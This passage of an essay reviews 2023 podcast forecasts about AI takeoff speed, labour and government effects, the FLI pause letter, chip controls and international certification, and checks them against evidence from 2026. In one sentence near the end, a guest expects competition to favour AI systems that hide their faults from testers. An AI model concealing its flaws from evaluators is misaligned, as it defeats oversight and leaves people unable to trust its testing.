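In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson described how this feedback might play out inside a laboratory. AI first makes researchers about five times as productive. Soon after, it can do everything that OpenAI and DeepMind employees do on a computer. Training a model takes far more compute than running it, so the chips that trained this system could run perhaps 100 million copies. The copies would look for ways to make AI more efficient. Davidson considered threefold gains in one part of the software ordinary, and three such gains multiply to a 27-fold gain. He thought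 AI would improve about 1,000-fold in a year unless companies deliberately slowed down, and he called that figure conservative.

Bottlenecks could make takeoff considerably longer. If AI does half the tasks in a research project instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, the project goes only twice as fast. Even if AI does 90 per cent of the tasks, the project goes at most ten times as fast. Research also needs experiments, which use scarce chips, and making more chips requires factories and physical work. Davidson accepted that automation of physical jobs, such as installing chips in a data centre, might come later. If these limits held growth in effective compute to 10 times a year, takeoff in the example would last four years. At six times a year, it would last just over five.

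Davidson also discussed these limits with Docker in Future of Life Institute's *Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy* (2023), which has chapters on bottlenecks to automating AI hardware and to takeoff as a whole, and a 16-minute chapter on a takeoff in three years. Slow adoption by other businesses would delay the economic effects but not necessarily the research, since AI companies can use their own models as soon as they have them.

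### Effects on work and government

Davidson thought that AI could eventually make the world economy grow ten times as fast as it had over the past century. Technological change as great as that of the last 50 years, from the crude computers of 1970 to modern laptops and smartphones, would then take five years. Nathan Labenz and Samuel Hammond described in more detail how AI might change workplaces and institutions.

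Labenz worked on AI at Waymark, a company that helps small businesses make videos, and began testing GPT-4 at the end of August 2022. He had just spent a year preparing data so that an older model could write usable scripts, and GPT-4 could write them without that preparation. In Future of Life Institute's *Nathan Labenz on the Cognitive Revolution, Red Teaming GPT-4, and Potential Dangers*, he described about 20 role-plays in which the model was his doctor, lawyer, mechanic or shop assistant. He also pretended to be his three-year-old, and GPT-4 kept up with the sudden changes in the story. When he asked about an old light fixture in his basement, it recommended a specific bulb that existed, although the web link it gave was false.

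After two months, Labenz concluded that GPT-4 had superhuman breadth but not depth. He thought it was better than the average person at almost everything, but he searched hard for a task on which it reliably beat an expert and found none. He expected later models to reliably beat experts at some tasks.

He also thought that a model could compete with experts before it reliably matched them. A 45-minute conversation with GPT-4 cost about a dollar, roughly a hundredth of what an expert would charge. Even if only one attempt in 100 gave an expert-level answer, 100 attempts would cost about as much as hiring the expert. This works only if someone can easily recognise the good answer. A programmer can test code to see whether it works, but a patient who receives 100 different diagnoses has no easy way to tell which is right.

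Labenz compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, when machines replaced human muscle power. Inventors needed about three generations to develop a good steam engine, and hand weavers still had a very hard time. AI is useful for many jobs on the day of its release and can spread around the world immediately, so he expected people to have much less time to adjust. He hoped for higher living standards but thought societies would need a new social contract, possibly with a universal basic income. His second episode, Future of Life Institute's *Nathan Labenz on How AI Will Transform the Economy* (2023), spends about 11 minutes on employment and ten on life without jobs.

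Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank in Washington, appeared in October. He expected AI to be able to learn any human task within the decade, and employers to adopt it easily. Earlier automation forced companies to redesign their work around a machine. But in The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI and Institutional Disruption*, a repeat of the FLI interview, he said that a human-level AI could watch an employee for an hour or two and then take over the job as it was. He therefore thought AGI would probably arrive while fax machines were still in use.

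Docker suggested that AI would take over tasks more gradually, perhaps 20 per cent and then 40 per cent, and Hammond agreed. The pace would depend on how reliable AI had to be at each task. Programmers were already using AI even though they had to correct its code, while regulators wanted self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers.

His larger argument was about transaction costs, the costs of finding someone to deal with, agreeing terms and checking that they keep to them. The economist Ronald Coase had used these costs to explain why companies exist. If hiring a contractor for every small job is too much trouble, it is cheaper to employ someone. Similar costs help to explain what governments do, since a private company that wanted to build a motorway might have to negotiate with 500 landowners. AI could lower many of these costs, because an AI agent that follows instructions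 needs little supervision and a model connected to a camera can watch people continuously. Companies and governments would then no longer need to do some of their current work themselves.

Hammond's model for this change was Uber, which replaced much of the work of taxi regulators with customer ratings and competition between apps. He expected private services to displace public ones in the same way across much of government. Liberal democracies would lose the most power, because their constitutions restrict surveillance and their procedures make reform slow. China's government, which has fewer restrictions, would become stronger. Hammond called the likely result in the West "techno-feudalist", meaning that people would depend on private organisations, each with its own rules, for security and other services.

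But cheap monitoring is useful to governments too. Hammond suggested that AI could look for corruption in the civil service, and he praised Estonia for rebuilding its public services around digital records. His prediction depends less on how AI affects transaction costs than on businesses adopting AI much faster than governments do.

### Has research outrun the bottlenecks?

The guests' forecasts depend on whether automated AI research can overcome the limits set by chips, experiments and adoption. Evidence from 2026 suggests that research has sped up considerably while the wider economy has changed much less.

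The most direct evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. In the example above, doubling the pace would cut the 6.6 years needed at Heim's rate to 3.3, close to Davidson's three. The comparison is rough because METR measured performance on tasks, not effective compute. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

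A second METR analysis (November 2026), *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used OpenAI's record of its base models' loss, a measure of their error in predicting unseen text, in this case the company's own code. Loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. Leahy's old objection still applies, since a lower loss does not show which new tasks a model can do, nor does a faster fall by itself show that AI caused it. He was also right that extrapolating a smooth curve could mislead people.

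Bottlenecks still seem to matter a great deal in the economy. Jason Furman (November 2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent including the accompanying stock market boom, but he called the signs that AI had made workers more productive "debatable and not large". GDP misses some benefits, as Leahy said, but a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution should eventually show up in it. Hammond's argument that adoption would be easy looks weaker, although he was describing human-level AI reliable enough for each job.

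Many forecasters still expect a much longer wait than Leahy did. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predictions, said 2047. Outperforming professionals in every such occupation is a higher standard than most definitions of AGI, because one difficult occupation would be enough to delay it. The institute polled both groups in April and May, before METR published either analysis.

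Davidson has since turned to a narrower question, whether AI could keep accelerating its own development without more chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* is an interview about his work on this with Daniel Eth. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If doubling the research effort at least doubles efficiency again, progress can sustain itself. If it raises efficiency only 1.4 times, the next round raises it about 1.2 times and the one after that 1.1 times. Together, these and all later gains would at most double efficiency. METR's findings do not settle which case is closer to the truth, because AI companies were also adding chips.

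### Scoring the 2023 forecasts

Labenz's prediction that AI would surpass human experts has come true in at least one field. In October and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released proofs that resolved problems specialists had failed to solve for decades. The rapid economic upheaval he predicted is not yet visible in Furman's productivity figures.

It is too early to judge Leahy's timeline. He gave AGI a 30 per cent chance of arriving within four or five years, a period that ends in January 2027 or January 2028. If it doesn't arrive by then, he would not be wrong, since he thought that more likely. By his weaker definition, AGI arrived before he made the forecast. The mathematical proofs are closer to his stronger definition, because the models had to find solutions that nobody had given them, but he wanted a system that could do this in any field.

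Nobody can check Davidson's three-year forecast until researchers agree when AI became able to do 20 per cent of cognitive work. A doubling in the pace of research is in the direction he predicted, but well short of the 1,000-fold yearly improvement he expected after full automation. Hammond wrote a detailed timeline of a techno-feudalist future, which he discusses in Future of Life Institute's *Samuel Hammond on AGI and Institutional Disruption* (2023). The gradual shift of power it predicts, from governments to private services, is hard to check, but he also made one small prediction with a clear deadline. A paper had found that GPT-4 could help to review scientific manuscripts but not replace human reviewers. Hammond replied "give it five years", which runs out in October 2028.

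## What governments and laboratories should do

If AGI might arrive within a decade or two, governments and laboratories have little time to prepare for it. In March 2023 FLI called for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 to allow more time for preparation.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a public and verifiable six-month pause, including "all key actors", in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. It asked governments to impose the pause if laboratories did not agree to one quickly. Other AI research could continue. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

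FLI's main reason was that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, including their creators, could understand, predict or reliably control. It also argued that unelected technology executives should not make such decisions for everyone. OpenAI had recently written that developers might at some point need to get independent review before training new systems and to limit how fast they increased compute. FLI replied that this point had come. It also asked for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of compute, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

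The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. At least five of the podcast's 21 guests that year also signed: Leahy, Tallinn, Yampolskiy, Omohundro and Brakel. FLI's list of prominent signatories includes three research scientists at DeepMind, but not the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, who would have had to carry out the pause.

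Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work FLI had cited in the letter. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4". She also thought the letter distracted from harms AI was already doing. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another cited researcher, said that AI could worsen dangers such as nuclear war and climate change without reaching human-level intelligence. Mitchell and her co-authors supported some of FLI's recommendations, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but they objected to the letter's "fearmongering and AI hype" in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

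AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* makes a more practical objection. Governments can contain nuclear weapons because the weapons are expensive and few people can build them, but language models are far cheaper and the knowledge to build them is widespread. A compressed version of Meta's LLaMA model already ran on a 2020 laptop. The newsletter instead proposes ordinary product safety and consumer protection, with different rules for a search engine and a medical assistant. These would address faults that already existed, such as the errors the news site CNET found in 41 of 77 financial articles drafted with an automated tool.

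In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) answered critics of its proposed six-month pause. It suggested that regulators could define "more powerful" AI by the compute used in training, and said that worrying about future AI did not mean ignoring present harms. It cited as a precedent the biologists who stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s and agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, in 1975. But most of those biologists worked at universities and were not racing to sell a product. FLI also said that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but conceded that its proposed reforms would take longer than the pause.

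### What six months would buy

In January, before the letter, Leahy spent seven minutes on slowing AI and another four on how governments should regulate it in the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on AI Safety and Why the World is Fragile* (2023). The fullest case for the pause came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and FLI. Nathan Labenz interviewed him in April for his own podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, in an episode titled *Pausing the AI Revolution?*. FLI released the interview on 6 July, more than halfway through the six months proposed for the pause.

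Tallinn said that FLI's team had discussed the letter on a call on 21 March and written it in a hurry. Many people, including some inside the laboratories, were privately worried about the race, and a public list of names would show each of them that others were too. Executives often said that the industry would need to coordinate without ever saying when, whereas the letter proposed a date.

The team repeatedly added and removed the six-month figure while drafting. They finally kept it because a short pause would give people "confidence that we can pause". Tallinn had also considered what would happen if the laboratories refused. If they rejected an indefinite pause, they could claim that they would have accepted a shorter one, but they would not have that excuse if they rejected six months.

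Tallinn also expected some technical benefits. Researchers could study existing models, starting with Neel Nanda's published list of 200 open problems, and develop tests of what a model could do. When Labenz asked what would make him comfortable with training GPT-5, Tallinn said that the risk need not be zero, but he did not name an acceptable level or a test that a laboratory would have to pass.

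He estimated that training a next-generation model carried a 1 to 50 per cent risk of destroying all life on the planet. Even at 1 per cent, ten such training runs would carry a combined risk of nearly 10 per cent. Laboratories have since trained several generations of more powerful models without such a catastrophe, which is strong evidence against the top of his range but very little evidence against the bottom.

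Tallinn thought only three organisations mattered for an immediate pause: OpenAI, Google with DeepMind, and Anthropic. He guessed that within two years between ten and 100 organisations, probably closer to ten, would be able to train a model like GPT-5, which would make an agreement harder to reach. He answered the objection that China would overtake a paused America by saying that the American laboratories were mainly racing one another, and that China's government was unlikely to let its companies release an AI they could not control. He did think international agreements would be necessary after about two years.

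Tallinn was an investor in Anthropic and an observer on its board. When Labenz brought up a leaked document in which the company reportedly planned a billion-dollar model, Tallinn would not confirm it but said that, if accurate, it was strong evidence of a race "that is going to get us killed".

### Controlling the chips

Tallinn compared training a large model to enriching uranium, which takes so much energy and equipment that governments can detect it. He compared copying a finished model to smuggling bomb-grade material. He therefore wanted governments to act at the training stage. An earlier episode, the Future of Life Institute's *Lennart Heim on Compute Governance* (April 2023), covers three ways they might do so.

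First, governments could monitor chips. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, Heim proposed a register of everyone with more than 5,000 advanced chips, along with a record of which customers used large numbers of them. Regulators could get most of this information from cloud companies, without finding every AI developer. Governments could also restrict access, for example by requiring a licence for a very large training run. Cloud access is much easier to control than exported chips, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time. Finally, governments can subsidise compute for people they want to help, such as university researchers who cannot afford to study the largest models.

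Chips suit this purpose because two people cannot use the same chip at once and very few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia designs many of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. Heim estimated that the rules would need to cover less than 1 per cent of all chips, so ordinary phones and laptops would be exempt.

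The United States had already tried a version of this in October 2022, when it banned sales to China of chips that exceeded two limits, one on calculating speed and the other on how fast chips exchange data, set at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia made a version with the same calculating speed that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, and continued selling to China. Heim thought the slower connection made training only 10 to 30 per cent more costly, which a country that cared about AI would pay. He expected stricter controls to become more effective over time. If each generation of chips is twice as fast as the last, a country that can buy only old chips needs 16 times as many to match the newest ones after four generations.

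More efficient algorithms, however, make oversight harder. If they halved the compute required for a given ability every year, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about ten in a decade. Regulators would then have to monitor small businesses and eventually homes. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Heim, thought the approach would work for only a decade or two, and Heim agreed that it mainly gave people more time.

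Monitoring also conflicts with privacy. Netflix rents computers from Amazon, a direct competitor, because it trusts that Amazon cannot see what it does with them. Chips with built-in controls might avoid some of this conflict, but Heim warned policymakers that hardware is much easier to hack than they tend to assume.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) adds that whoever controls the chips could gain too much power, and that some dangerous models need few chips. Sean Ekins's drug-discovery algorithm shows how harmful a specialised system can be. The paper recommends leaving small-scale computing alone and using chip controls only for risks that governments must prevent because punishing someone afterwards would be too late.

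### Certifying countries

A company that dislikes its government's rules can train its model abroad. To prevent this, Heim proposed selling advanced chips only to countries that enforce similar rules. Robert Trager, a scholar of international relations, discussed a more general version of this approach with Docker in August, in the Future of Life Institute's *Robert Trager on International AI Governance and Cybersecurity at AI Companies* (2023).

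*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than inspect companies itself. Each government would license and supervise its own developers, and the organisation would check whether that supervision met an agreed standard. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

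The plan borrows from existing bodies for aviation, shipping and financial crime. The International Civil Aviation Organization, for example, audits how well governments oversee their airlines, and a country can refuse flights from places with poor oversight, so airlines have a reason to want a competent regulator at home. Trager and his co-authors hope AI companies would likewise press their governments to regulate competently.

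An aeroplane from an uncertified country is much easier to recognise than a shirt whose manufacturer used an uncertified AI to plan its deliveries. For the shirt, customs officers would have to rely on paperwork from the companies they were checking. The strength of the threat also depends on which countries have joined. A ban by a few small countries would barely matter to the United States or China, and a ban by one of those two on the other's goods would be a trade war. The plan covers only civilian AI, so it would not settle the military rivalry that makes governments reluctant to slow down. It would work best once the largest economies had already agreed on what they wanted to prevent.

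### Bletchley, the EU and weapons

FLI's Mark Brakel appeared on the podcast on 17 November, two weeks after the largest economies met at Bletchley Park. At that summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in signing a declaration that the most capable AI could cause catastrophic harm, but they accepted no limits on training. Brakel discussed the summit and then spent 11 minutes on whether officials knew enough about AI, according to the Future of Life Institute chapter list.

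He then spent about 12 minutes on the EU's AI Act, which was in its final negotiations. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk and places strict requirements on high-risk ones, such as hiring. FLI had publicly supported the law, so Brakel was assessing it as an advocate. He spent another ten minutes on open-source models, which anyone can download and change. These models pose a problem for both Heim's and Trager's proposals, because a regulator that can stop a training run still cannot recall a model already downloaded to thousands of private computers.

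Brakel finished with autonomous weapons, the subject of Frank Sauer's interview in December. Sauer and Docker discussed killer drones, cheap defences against them and whether soldiers would trust the machines too much, and ended with the prospects for regulation, which have slowly improved since. In September 2026 ministers and UN officials at a forum that the Future of Life Institute co-sponsored called for talks on a binding treaty. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules (*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, The Science Diplomat, November 2026). Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

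### Crawford's alternative

Jason Crawford was the guest least in favour of a general slowdown, because he saw safety as part of progress. Cars and aeroplanes became much safer as engineers improved them, without a six-month pause in production. Crawford looked to technical solutions, insurance and bug bounties to make AI safer in a similar way.

An insurer that has to pay for accidents will charge a careless developer more, which gives the developer a financial reason to be careful. Bounties help developers learn of faults before criminals do. Insurance and bounties have two large advantages over a pause. They don't require the United States and China to agree, and they don't require a regulator to know beforehand which training run will be dangerous.

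The best reply combines points from several other guests. Insurers set prices from past losses, so they need accidents that are fairly common and survivable. If Tallinn was even roughly right about the risk, no insurer could cover it, and nobody would be left to make a claim after an extinction. Yampolskiy's worry about a single irreversible mistake applies to any method that relies on learning from mistakes. Bounties have a different weakness. Hendrycks expected competition to favour AI systems that hide their faults from testers, which would make those faults harder for bounty hunters to find.

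This reply is strong only for the worst risks. Insurers understand losses from wrong medical advice, leaked data and ordinary accidents, and a six-month pause in training would not have fixed these problems in models already on sale. The two sides' positions also overlap. In the letter, FLI called for liability for harm caused by AI, without which companies would have little reason to buy insurance, and Tallinn hoped a pause would push companies to invent safer ways of training.

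### Could rivals slow down together?

Crawford's tools can work one company at a time, but a pause, chip controls and certification depend on whether rivals accept the same limits and whether anyone can catch cheaters.

The laboratories did not adopt the six-month pause the letter called for, and no government imposed one. Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) in September that executives had kept going because they were locked in a "race to the bottom", and that he had not expected the letter to stop them. This shows how weak a voluntary appeal is during a race, but it is less informative about an enforced pause, which nobody tried.

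The closest thing to a pause came more than three years later, from a single company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (November 2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Six weeks is less than a quarter of the pause FLI had asked for, and smaller-scale research continues. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, the AI Futures Project (December 2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

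By Tallinn's reasoning, even a short delay has value because it shows that a leading laboratory can stop. But Anthropic chose the date, length and conditions of its delay and did not have to trust a competitor, so the delay provides little evidence about whether laboratories could pause together.

Governments have moved slowly too. The EU passed its AI Act but has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Those duties concern particular uses of AI and would not have slowed the training of frontier models, but the postponement shows that governments can delay rules even after passing them.

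In early December 2026, three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were before the US Congress or in draft (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to the pause letter because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could check compliance more directly than by counting chips. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

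Such a law could do much of what Tallinn wanted without a treaty, because the race he feared most was between American companies. It would not bind China, and an agreement between the two countries would need checks that neither side could fake, which researchers are still developing. Heim discussed verification systems that would let the parties to such an agreement "trust math over people" in a later talk, *Day 2 Opening Remarks*.
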